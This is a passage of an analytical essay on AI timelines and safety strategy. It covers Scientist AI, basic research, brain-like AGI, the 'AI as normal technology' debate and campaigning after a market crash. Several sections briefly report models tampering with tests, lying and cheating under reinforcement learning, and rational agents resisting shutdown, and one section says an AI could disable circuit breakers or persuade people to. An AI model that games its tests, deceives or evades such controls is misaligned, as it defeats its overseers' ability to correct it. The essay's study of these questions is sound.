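A single research programme can also prepare for several possible arrival dates. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call this "anytime preparedness". It means pursuing quick projects alongside ambitious ones, so that the best results so far are ready to use whenever the danger comes.

Their programme aims to build a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. In the short term, they would adapt an existing model into a guardrail that estimates how much harm could follow if another AI carried out a request. In the long term, they would train a new system from scratch so that it did not inherit the habits that current models pick up from imitating people and seeking rewards. They expect the long-term version to offer much stronger safety assurances,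 but only the guardrail may be ready if dangerous AI comes first.

Some of Ord's slow projects could also be useful before they are finished. A doctoral student can publish papers along the way, and an author can put the main argument of a book into an essay in the first year. A treaty offers much less until governments sign it, and an official ten years from a senior post has little influence, so these projects are the hardest to pursue without betting that transformative AI will arrive late.

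Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction for governments. Technical expertise, the capacity to test AI systems and forums for international coordination are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, while strict safety requirements make most sense if it is near. They recommend that security policy assume the earlier plausible dates and that economic policy respond to measured effects on jobs, provided that governments build retraining and insurance schemes in advance. They also warn that if transformative AI arrives later than expected, rules written for an early arrival could favour large companies over small ones and prevent useful research, a loss that would be impossible to measure.

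### Whether the November forecasts weaken the case

Ord still gave 2038 as his median in the July interview, four months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. If the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues is right, few five-year projects begun today would finish in time.

Supporters of Ord's view can point to how often the same forecasters have changed their minds. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. About three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little before the jump in November. Forecasts that move by years within a few months are a poor reason to commit everything to one date, and even the November forecast leaves at least a 35% chance that AI will not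 outdo top experts before 2028.

The November forecast also assumes nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, yet the same post calls for a pause followed by an international agreement. If governments take that advice, AI may arrive much later than forecast, and the world will need people who have spent years working out how to verify a treaty.

Ord also expects delay because he thinks a newly built superintelligence, like a brilliant graduate, would still lack experience, relationships and trust. He thinks it could need anything from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. This is a better reason to expect a slow economic transformation than a late deadline for safety work, since an AI might be able to seize power long before it could run a large company well.

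None of these replies justifies the one-in-five chance used in the book example. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved mostly towards earlier dates during 2026. Suppose a planner takes the November forecast to mean an 80% chance of arrival by the end of 2031 and the expert panel's to mean 10%, and weights them four-fifths and one-fifth. The chance of arrival within five years is then about two-thirds, as in the last row of the table, and a slow project has to be three to seven times as good as the best quick alternative. An ordinary doctorate would usually fail that test, though a rare opportunity to found a field or lead a government institute might still pass.

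## The case for basic research that outlasts current methods

Foundational research is one of the slow projects on Ord's list, and some researchers would put it first. They expect transformative AI to work differently from today's large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as Claude. If they are right, much of today's safety work is about the wrong kind of system. A long wait would give researchers time to work on theoretical questions that hurried work leaves out, such as how to choose the goals of a system more capable than its makers.

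### How many ideas are missing

AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen sets out this position in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, an essay written before the acceleration of 2026. He gives AGI a 3 to 10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years of writing, and a further 40 to 45% chance of arriving in the following 45 years. His median is around 2075. He has little faith in these figures and says he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires.

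He thinks AGI will come from combining several deep ideas about intelligence. Researchers already have some of them, such as search, probability and gradient descent (the method by which neural networks learn from their errors), but he suspects others are missing. These ideas often build on one another, so hiring more researchers does little to speed up their discovery.

To turn this into dates, he suggests starting from a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes how long it takes for a set number of events to happen one after another at a constant average rate. If each missing idea takes ten years to find on average, the chance of finding all of them within ten years is 63% for one idea, 8% for three, and 0.4% for five. If these three cases are considered equally likely, the overall chance within ten years is 24%, with a long tail of later dates. The date depends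 mostly on the number of missing ideas, which nobody knows how to count.

Benson-Tilsen uses the same view to answer Carl Shulman, who argues that the yearly chance of AGI is unusually high because companies are increasing computing power about four times as fast as in most of AI's history. Benson-Tilsen replies that Shulman's argument works only if every necessary input is growing, and that one such input, original thought about intelligence, grows slowly because many new researchers apply and vary existing ideas.

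He also warns against judging language models as if they were people. Someone who talks fluently about a branch of mathematics can usually recognise its structures in new settings. He argues that a model can produce the same sentences without that ability, because its training favours tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered by data. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help is strong evidence against him, since the problem was 167 years old and the training data contained no solution. His median of 2075 is now hard to defend, but his advice holds even if there is only a modest chance that something important is still missing.

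Even if transformative AI requires something current methods lack, the wait for it may be short. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted *a* years will probably last about *a* more. Under this rule, the chance that no successor appears in the next *t* years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within about five years. He adds that if scaling stopped working, companies would spend a few months trying ideas they already had, with vast computing power ready for whichever one worked.

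The Lindy's law estimate is for the arrival of one new paradigm, and the Erlang example shows how much longer the wait becomes if AGI needs several. But nobody can rule out that one is enough, so a stall in language models could end abruptly with a kind of AI that few safety researchers have studied.

### Work for the extra decades

Benson-Tilsen believes that alignment, or making AI pursue the aims its makers intend, is so hard that everyone will die if AGI arrives within five years. By Delaney's reasoning that people should focus on scenarios where success is still possible, he should then work on whatever would help in 20 or 50 years. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues more generally that anyone who is sure no quick approach can work should choose long projects, however soon they expect AI. The post's author does not accept that premise,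 and a reader replied that nobody can be confident of it because people have barely tried the quick approaches.

His argument about funding doesn't depend on such despair. Suppose everyone agrees, correctly, that projects which help within ten years matter most. If each funder supports the top few projects on the same list without checking what the others have left out, quick projects get more money than they can use well, while a project that would help in thirty years gets none. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects because they expect a refusal, and funders see no good proposals and assume there is nothing to fund. Benson-Tilsen repeats the complaint that the field puts too much into plans for AGI within ten years in a later discussion, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* One large funder that looked at the whole field could correct much of this with a small part of its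 budget.

Besides alignment research and a moratorium on building more capable AI, Benson-Tilsen proposes raising human intelligence. If today's researchers cannot solve alignment in time but more intelligent people could, producing those people a year sooner is almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. Any method that worked only before birth would take some twenty years to help, so it would help only if AGI is at least that far away. He also wants people to develop "confrontation-worthy empathy", which means understanding AI developers well enough that they will listen when told their success would kill everyone. He thinks therapists and others with related skills do not push themselves hard enough, and he gives no example of anyone succeeding.

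*AI timelines and strategies* (Constantin, 2015), a guest post for the forecasting group AI Impacts, considered how to preserve safety ideas. If basic safety research takes 10 to 20 years, it is pointless when AI is ten years away, worthwhile when AI is fifty years away, and can wait when AI is more than a hundred years away. In the fifty-year case, Constantin expected at least one AI winter first, and thought it would be good if safety research continued while AI progress stalled. Theory is more likely to continue than most safety work because it requires money for salaries but not for a data centre. A few neural network researchers similarly persisted through years of little funding, and a crash might also leave cheap computing power for experiments.

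Constantin also pointed out that the people who will make the critical decisions may be just starting their careers, or not yet born. Someone in 1965 who wanted to influence the AI of 2015 might have achieved little by lobbying the leading companies. She proposed instead getting the theory into mainstream textbooks, so that computer science students in 2050 would learn it even if worrying about AI had long gone out of fashion.

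Her advice has a mixed record after eleven years. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed when she wrote, which supports her warning against planning around current companies. But Google DeepMind already existed and still leads the field, and the boom in deep neural networks has not ended. Anyone who ignored the leading laboratories of 2015 on the assumption that they would fade missed a chance to influence DeepMind.

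### A successor modelled on the brain

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, argues that current methods will be succeeded by what he calls "brain-like AGI". He thinks the human cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which nobody yet understands, and that someone will eventually build this kind of AGI by copying or reinventing it. His main evidence is that a small genome specifies a single brain design, and people with that design invented farming, computers and rockets without any modification to it for those tasks. He guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away but puts little weight on the numbers.

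This kind of AI would leave very little time for safety research once people could see it coming. Byrnes guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of work would separate the first impressive results from superintelligence. He also thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. Tens of thousands of groups or individuals could then do it, and regulators who monitor giant data centres would hardly slow them down. These are guesses about a machine that does not exist, but if they are roughly right, researchers would have to finish the safety work before they have anything to experiment on.

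Byrnes's review of 2025, *My AGI safety research*, explains how such work might be used. A brain-like AGI would learn by reinforcement, so its programmers would need a reward function, the code that scores what the system does. While the system is weak, they can try a simple reward function, see the system misbehave, switch it off and try again. Eventually the system becomes too capable for this to be safe, and they look for a published solution, which Byrnes wants them to find. He studies the instincts that lead people to care about each other, because these show that a reward function can sometimes produce kindness. At the end of 2025 he had two broad plans, but he thought both had severe problems that might be impossible to solve.

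Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might resist even billions of dollars of effort, and he expected language models to help find the next paradigm only as other software tools do. After the proof, the comparison with other software tools is hard to defend. In February 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that models might keep improving at some things, as chess programs do, and still never match people at others. That may be true, but he could say it after almost any new success. He is more persuasive when he presents his research as a hedge, since nobody knows what form AGI will take and hardly anyone is preparing for the form he studies.

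### Why today's AI may be unusually safe

A new paradigm could also be harder to align. Forethought contrasts today's models, which are pretrained on human writing, with a system that learns from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft and would not need to understand what people value. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the researcher Garriga-Alonso as saying that pretrained models understand human values "fairly innately". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says they also inherit many humanlike motivations.

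Understanding what people value doesn't ensure that a system will act on those values, since a fraudster understands them too. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes explains why text-trained models might also act on them. Pretraining turns observations directly into behavior, so if people write a certain thing in a certain situation, the model learns to write it too. A pure reinforcement learner that observes a man queueing for ice cream learns only that queueing leads to ice cream. It will queue if getting ice cream is rewarding, but it has no reason to act for the man's benefit. If such a system is kind to people, that may be because kindness currently leads to reward.

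Byrnes uses partly invented numbers to illustrate how much pretraining contributes. In his example, an untrained model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing the correct proof of a hard theorem. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on human feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. By these figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten, or 95% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, although Byrnes says 99%. On this view, later training mostly selects among things the model could already do.

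The advantage could also disappear gradually without any new paradigm. Training on human feedback removes rude and incoherent behaviour, but it cannot distinguish a model that is reliably good from one that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards success however the model achieves it, and Byrnes cites users who found that the resulting models lied and cheated more. He expects the problem to get worse as companies do more of this training. Bengio and his colleagues see imitation itself as a risk, which is one reason they proposed Scientist AI.

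If Byrnes is right, a stall in language models is dangerous because companies will look for a replacement. Forethought still expects a longer wait to reduce the overall risk of a takeover, partly because society will know more by then. That knowledge helps only if it applies to the AI that people eventually build.

### What Google DeepMind assumes

Most laboratories leave their assumptions about future methods unstated, but in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) state Google DeepMind's assumption that the current paradigm will remain the main route to more capable AI for the foreseeable future. They look about five years ahead, to 2030. The paradigm has a strong record, they see no mature rival, and companies have little incentive to fund alternatives while it keeps producing progress. They also want safety measures that developers could apply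 at short notice, which favours methods that fit today's systems.

They consider two ways they could be wrong. If progress slows drastically, much of their research becomes less relevant, but the danger also becomes less pressing, so they expect the plan to "fail relatively gracefully". If a new paradigm takes over, they will have to rethink their whole approach.

Shah and colleagues treat a stall in progress and a shift to new methods as separate possibilities, but a stall makes a shift more likely. Companies have little incentive to fund alternatives while current methods keep improving, but they have more once progress stalls. A stall that looks harmless could therefore lead to a serious problem a few years later, after the safety budget has gone. DeepMind can be right to concentrate on current methods today and still need some people working on their successors if progress stops.

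Their definition of the paradigm is also broad. It covers any approach that relies on more computation and data, on learning and search, and on better algorithms, including programs that taught themselves Go. Parts of Byrnes's brain-like AGI would fit this definition, yet he doubts that "amplified oversight", a central part of DeepMind's plan in which AI helps people judge the work of other AI, would work on it. He argues that if a system has spent six months learning how to run a particular company, a supervisor who spot-checks one decision lacks the knowledge to judge it. A safety method can therefore fail even if the paradigm, broadly defined, has not changed.

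### Which safety work survived the last change

Safety research has already been through one large change. In the mid-2010s, much of it concerned idealised rational agents or programs that learned to play games. Then language models became the field's main subject, and researchers found out which parts of their earlier work still applied.

The theory of rational agents, much of it from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, modeled an AI as something that picks whatever action best achieves its goal. Such an agent has a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot achieve its goal once it is off. Researchers therefore asked how to make an AI corrigible, or willing to accept correction. The concept is still used, but their expectation that useful agents would resist control by default has held up less well. Shapira used to think an AI might go to extremes even to make a cup of coffee.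 By early 2026 he was using coding agents that did long tasks and then waited for the next instruction. Byrnes thinks some theorists wrongly assumed that an advanced AI would care only about outcomes, when it could also care about how it behaves, like someone who wants to be a good friend. The theory may become more relevant again if reinforcement learning makes models pursue outcomes more single-mindedly.

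Work on specification gaming, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, lasted better. For example, a program playing Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. Byrnes recalls that people began to mock this worry once chatbots arrived, because a model asked to help make paperclips gives ordinary, sensible help. But the problem came back when companies started to reward models for passing automatic tests, since a model that writes code can sometimes pass by tampering with the test. The broader finding about badly chosen rewards needed almost no revision, although the fear of a machine that takes spoken requests too literally has mostly faded.

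Learning from human preferences was the greatest practical success. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking a person about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. The same technique later turned raw text predictors into helpful chatbots. The robot had to learn the entire movement from these comparisons, whereas a language model already has a wide range of behaviour and only has to be steered towards the better parts. Engineers even penalise the model for drifting too far from its pretrained state, because strong optimisation makes it produce nonsense that scores well, such as one word repeated endlessly. Byrnes doubts the technique would work on brain-like AGI, which would need such strong optimisation to learn anything useful.

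Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network, had to redo much more. Chris Olah and his colleagues began with image networks, where they found units that detect curves and traced how these combine to detect larger objects. Language models pass information between words through a mechanism those networks lacked. One of the team's main tools, generating a picture that strongly excites a chosen unit, has no good equivalent for text. The general approach of looking for meaningful features and the circuits that connect them carried over, and the team's experience helped it make quick progress. The team also ran into the same obstacle again, since single units in both kinds of network often respond to several unrelated things.

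Capability evaluations ought to carry over to new methods most easily, because they measure what a system does, not how it works. Shah and colleagues choose tasks that stand in for dangerous abilities and set a score at which extra safeguards become necessary. Developers could run the same tests on any future AI. But there is little historical evidence that evaluations carry over. Scores on Atari games revealed little about language models, and most tests for dangerous abilities were developed alongside those models, so they haven't yet been through a change of paradigm. Evaluations also give useful warning only if abilities grow gradually. Byrnes guesses that getting from a harmless result to superintelligence would take 30 person-years of work or fewer, which a large team could complete between two rounds of testing.

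### A test for present work

Descriptions of problems generally outlasted solutions. The techniques that survived assumed little about the system. Preference learning needs only outputs that people can compare, while generating images that activate a unit needs a vision network. A researcher can therefore list the features of today's AI that a result depends on and ask how many a successor would share. As a rough guide, a successor is more likely to share older features. In Astral Codex Ten's history, neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from 2010, transformers from 2017, and models that reason step by step in words from 2024. The table applies this test to some current work.

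| Present work | What it depends on | What would probably survive |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of deception | AI that reasons in words | Very little, if the successor does not |
| Shaping a model's character with written principles | Pretraining on human text | The principles, but not the training method |
| Tracing features and circuits | Trained neural networks | The approach, but few of the detailed findings |
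| Testing for dangerous abilities | Behaviour that people can observe | The tests, but perhaps not the warning time |
| Designing reward functions | Reinforcement learning | Nearly all of it, if Byrnes is right about the successor |
| Monitoring large data centres | Training that needs vast computing power | All of it, unless training becomes cheap |

The test covers one change of paradigm and five lines of work that people still remember. Researchers have probably forgotten others that produced nothing lasting, so the true survival rate may be lower. The change was also from game-playing programs to language models, which both use deep learning, and the next change could be larger.

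Work that fails the test may still be worth doing. Language models will probably help design, test and monitor whatever replaces them, so it matters whether people can trust these models. Byrnes thought in 2025 that language models were not competent enough to make a huge difference. That objection is much weaker after the progress of 2026.

More effort should go to possible successors to language models if few people are preparing for them. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of the field expects language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. Suppose that 95% of safety work assumes this and 5% prepares for a successor. Cotton-Barratt's rule is that the value of an extra hour is inversely proportional to the total work on a problem. An hour spent on the successor would then be worth 19 times as much as an hour spent on language models, provided each turns out to be what matters.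 Working on the successor is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks there is more than a 5% chance that it will matter instead of language models. If having to guess at its design makes the hour only a tenth as useful, the threshold rises to about 34%.

The calculation also assumes the rest of the field cannot switch in time. If a new paradigm is visible for five years before it becomes dangerous, thousands of researchers can move to it and study real systems, and today's guesswork will add little. If the warning is as short as Byrnes expects, they will have to use whatever theory already exists. Nobody has good evidence on how long the warning would be. But a few dozen theorists cost very little compared with the rest of the field, and they could keep working even if a stall closed the larger laboratories.

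## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Some safety work can stay useful if AI methods change because it does not depend on how AI works. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, gives the same protection whether the customer had help from a language model, a later AI modelled on the brain or no AI at all. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for putting measures of this kind at the centre of AI policy.

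Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, rather than as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and possibly superintelligent. They think keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

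None of this depends on progress stalling. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in the essay surged, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that some of their new supporters had misunderstood it. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep rising quickly, as *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view.

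### From invention to adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the path from a new method to a changed economy into four stages.

| Stage | Example in software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | Coding agents | Making a capable model reliable |
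| Early adoption | Programmers learning to work with agents | Learning time and worries about safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user or team | Reorganising firms, changing laws and customs |

The first three stages can go fairly quickly, but adaptation takes decades. Narayanan's example in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote at a machine learning conference, is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one engine that drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners first tried replacing only the steam boilers with electric generators, which did not work. It took 40 years to develop factories that sent power wherever it was needed and arranged the machines along an assembly line. Owners also had to change how they trained, hired and fired people.

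Unreliable AI also slows adoption. An agent that scores 70% on a benchmark might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, so a firm can safely hand those tasks over. Or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of its attempts at any task, so someone has to check all its work. Narayanan's team measured this consistency and other kinds of reliability in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

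Even reliable AI may speed up only part of a job. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were perhaps a third of a software engineer's work before AI agents. The rest was deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding and debugging instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would go 1.5 times as fast, because two-thirds of the work would remain.

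He also thinks that today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without improving, as firms connect them to other systems and governments revise the rules that block their use. If so, AI would keep spreading into hospitals, courts and power grids during a stall, and accidents and attacks would spread with it. If the safety field disbanded when benchmark scores stopped rising, it would not be there to deal with most of them.

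### Why they doubt superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. They think human performance at most tasks depends far more on learning and tools than on biology. AI is one of those tools, so better AI also makes people more capable. They therefore compare AI working alone with people working with AI, and they see few tasks where, as in chess, raw computation gives the machine a decisive advantage. They predict, for instance, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events.

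Other limits on AI come from outside the technology. A new medicine may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, no matter how capable its designer is. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan says that an AI system's power also depends on its environment, which people control. He repeated this argument in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (October 2026).

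They apply the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. An AI that designed its own successor would still have to wait for the trials. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan said he did not expect self-improvement to be an exception to the usual patterns of adoption. They are more cautious in a footnote to the guide, where they acknowledge that the whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

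The argument is stronger for curing diseases than for causing harm. An AI does not need to outdo every team of forecasters or finish a clinical trial to break into a bank's computers. People control where they deploy AI, but a firm may feel it has to hand decisions to AI if its rivals have. Narayanan says that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be catastrophic for democracy and human dignity even if the AI were aligned, and that preventing it will take hard political work.

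### Safety in the surrounding systems

An AI model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the email is for marketing or phishing. The email provider can detect phishing more easily because it can see who sent the message, how many people received it and where its links lead. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, compares trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to design a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

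Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends guarding against a model's own misbehaviour with auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong, and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its task requires. A hospital that used AI to book appointments could deny it access to prescriptions, log what it did and keep staff who could take over. The hospital could do all this without knowing the model's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think control without alignment is possible and does not look particularly hard.

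*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects the claims that control is enough, that AI will be slow to spread, and that strict speed limits apply to its progress. It accepts that controls help with weaker systems but predicts that they will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. For example, a circuit breaker protects a hospital only if the AI cannot disable it or persuade someone else to.

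### What resilience involves

Resilience is the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it partly because experts disagree deeply about what AI will become. They argue that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They therefore want governments to reduce the uncertainty and, meanwhile, to choose measures that help in many different futures.

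Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sorts its proposals into four groups. The first protects democratic institutions and civil society, and the second builds the technical and legal capacity that defenders need. The third is useful whatever happens to AI. The fourth makes sense only if AI stays under human control, so it doesn't meet the requirement that proposals help in many possible futures.

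The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) gives the most detail. On computer security, it recommends that experts use AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which currently have little defence. It also recommends extending bug bounties, or rewards for reporting flaws, beyond technology companies' own products. Against biological attacks, it calls for better screening of synthetic DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help so that others can close the gaps they find.

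"AI as Normal Technology" uses software testing as a precedent. Fuzzers are programs that feed huge numbers of odd inputs into other software until something breaks, and for years they have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Although anyone can download them, defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. The paper concedes that earlier changes were rougher, and that for a while teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites.

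The precedent is less helpful for biology, where no defense can reach the public overnight the way a software patch can. Several of the biological measures also restrict access to dangerous things, much as nonproliferation does, but they restrict materials instead of models. Restrictions on materials are easier to enforce because someone has to ship them.

### Why they oppose nonproliferation

For AI, nonproliferation means keeping the most capable systems in a few hands. Controls on nuclear weapons have been at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such bottleneck for AI. The main techniques are well known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

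A government trying to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading would therefore have to keep adding restrictions. It might start by limiting chip exports, then license each new model, ban downloadable ones and perhaps restrict where researchers can travel. Power would become concentrated in a few companies and agencies, which "AI as Normal Technology" argues makes society less resilient. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still make the restrictions ineffective. Dangerous capabilities would then reach everyone at once, and defenders who had relied on the restrictions would be unprepared.

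They accept that a short delay can help. Testing a model before release, if governments do it well, gives defenders time to prepare. How much six months' warning helps a hospital depends almost entirely on whether it uses the time to repair its systems. Their case is therefore strongest against restrictions adopted instead of building resilience, and much weaker against temporary restrictions that come with funding for defence.

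### A twenty-year programme

Over twenty years, this approach would move many safety researchers from testing models to studying how AI fails in use. They would ask what an agent in a bank can access, who notices its mistakes and whether the bank can operate without it. Narayanan's team is already moving this way. It had an agent build an app and submit it to Apple's App Store, and plans an early warning system for AI abilities that could change particular industries.

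Governments would have the most to do. "AI as Normal Technology" calls for legislation, money, cooperation between agencies, and fast warnings to the people who run vulnerable systems. It also supports training workers, teaching people about AI and opening up public data, so that useful AI spreads. Private funders could not protect every hospital in a country, but they could pay for the first trials, for technical standards and for experts to work inside government, and then press officials to take over the cost.

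Much of this resilience work would keep its value through a stall, since a power company benefits from more secure software whether or not AGI arrives soon. But these measures were already worthwhile before AI, and governments neglected them anyway. "AI as Normal Technology" calls the US government's record on resilience underwhelming and blames veto points that have accumulated over decades. Fear of AI may finally persuade governments to fund these measures, in which case the best time to seek funding is before a stall.

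### The evidence of 2026

Williams shares much of this scepticism and has interviewed Narayanan on his podcast. He calls such scepticism "responsible" when it accepts that AI is improving rapidly and does not predict that deep learning will soon stall. He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But he finds no sceptical argument conclusive, so he thinks sceptics must accept that superintelligence might be imminent and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe what they see as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to the others, because a policy designed only for the median outcome could fail if things turn out worse.

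The year's results make the problem more pressing. Williams cites thousands of previously unknown flaws that AI found in widely used software, and a computer-checked proof of a Millennium Prize problem, two months before the Riemann hypothesis was settled. In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to making the surprising connections between fields that people associate with great discoveries, although he allowed for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics.

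The distinction between capability and adoption answers part of this. Narayanan has long said that AI does best where a computer can check the answer, as with a formal proof, and producing proofs does not change how institutions such as hospitals are organised. The lack of any large effect on employment so far also fits his account. The distinction supports his economic forecast well but does little to defend his claims about creativity.

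Slow adoption does not help much with misuse either. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs, but he thinks AI's unpredictable dangers make it abnormal (*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026). In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adapt. They rely on resilience to deal with misuse, but governments have mostly not built it.

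Adoption is also fastest inside the AI companies, where any runaway progress would begin. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is possible only if AI speeds up at least eleven-twelfths of the work. That is far more than the third that Narayanan assigns to coding. Research has no customers to satisfy, but the figure suggests that his bottlenecks may be weakest inside these companies, where they matter most for safety. In August he and Kapoor reported, from two early case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Both reports could be true, since people still direct the work at Anthropic.

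In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything people can. If AI lacks a skill, a company can pay people to record themselves using it and train the next model on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such learning to be slow because it needs feedback from the real world. They think people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

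They have also said what would prove them wrong. In late 2025, they and three *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. If companies develop and deploy it within a decade, the normal technology view will have failed. Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast looks too cautious after this year's proofs, although mathematics is easier to check than science.

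The statement also lists policies that both sides support: independent audits, whistleblower protections, technical expertise in government, and not giving AI autonomous control of critical systems. Both sides call alignment unsolved and want more research on it, although Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as one safeguard among several. A funder who sees even a 10% chance of strong AGI within the decade therefore has reason to pay for alignment research alongside resilience.

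## The case for using a market crash to win restrictions

Binding limits on AI companies might be easier to win after a market crash, when the companies have less money and fewer allies, whereas resilience may be easiest to fund before a stall, while people still fear AI. Remmelt Ellen, who has worked with the protest group Stop AI and publishes under his first name, is the main advocate of using a crash to win limits. In *Preparing for an AI Market Crash*, a sequence of three posts, Remmelt (2025) urges campaigners to get ready before the crash.

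He expects executives to be too busy raising money to fight new rules. Journalists would turn on companies they had praised, and the public would be angry about the wasted money as well as the harm AI had done. Politicians would have less reason to listen to the industry's lobbyists. For a short time, campaigners could press governments to enforce existing laws and pass new ones, such as limits on computing power, restrictions on data scraping, protections for workers and product liability.

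Remmelt thinks the period after a crash would be so valuable that even people who consider a crash very unlikely should prepare for it. If the chance of a crash is 10%, preparation that helps only after a crash must be ten times as effective as ordinary campaigning to have the same expected value. Building a coalition needs a smaller advantage, because a coalition is also useful without a crash.

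Remmelt would also rather act on a crash than wait for a "warning shot", an accident in which AI causes or nearly causes a catastrophe. He points out in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025) that an AI capable of a convincing accident is already dangerous, and that investors might keep backing an industry with such a powerful product. Events at OpenAI in 2026 partly support his view. Zheng Xutong (2026) reported in Chinese for the business outlet Yicai in October that OpenAI had ruled out listing its shares that year after a series of safety incidents, and had suspended training and use of its frontier models with outside tools. But it released another model, GPT-6.2, within weeks.

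The financial figures in the posts are out of date. In April 2025, Remmelt wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year and that the bubble would probably burst by 2027. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, more than 11 times the figure a year earlier. By the end of October, its sales were running at about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

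OpenAI is closer to his description. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* puts the company's revenue for that quarter at $10 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for.

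### What campaigners would prepare

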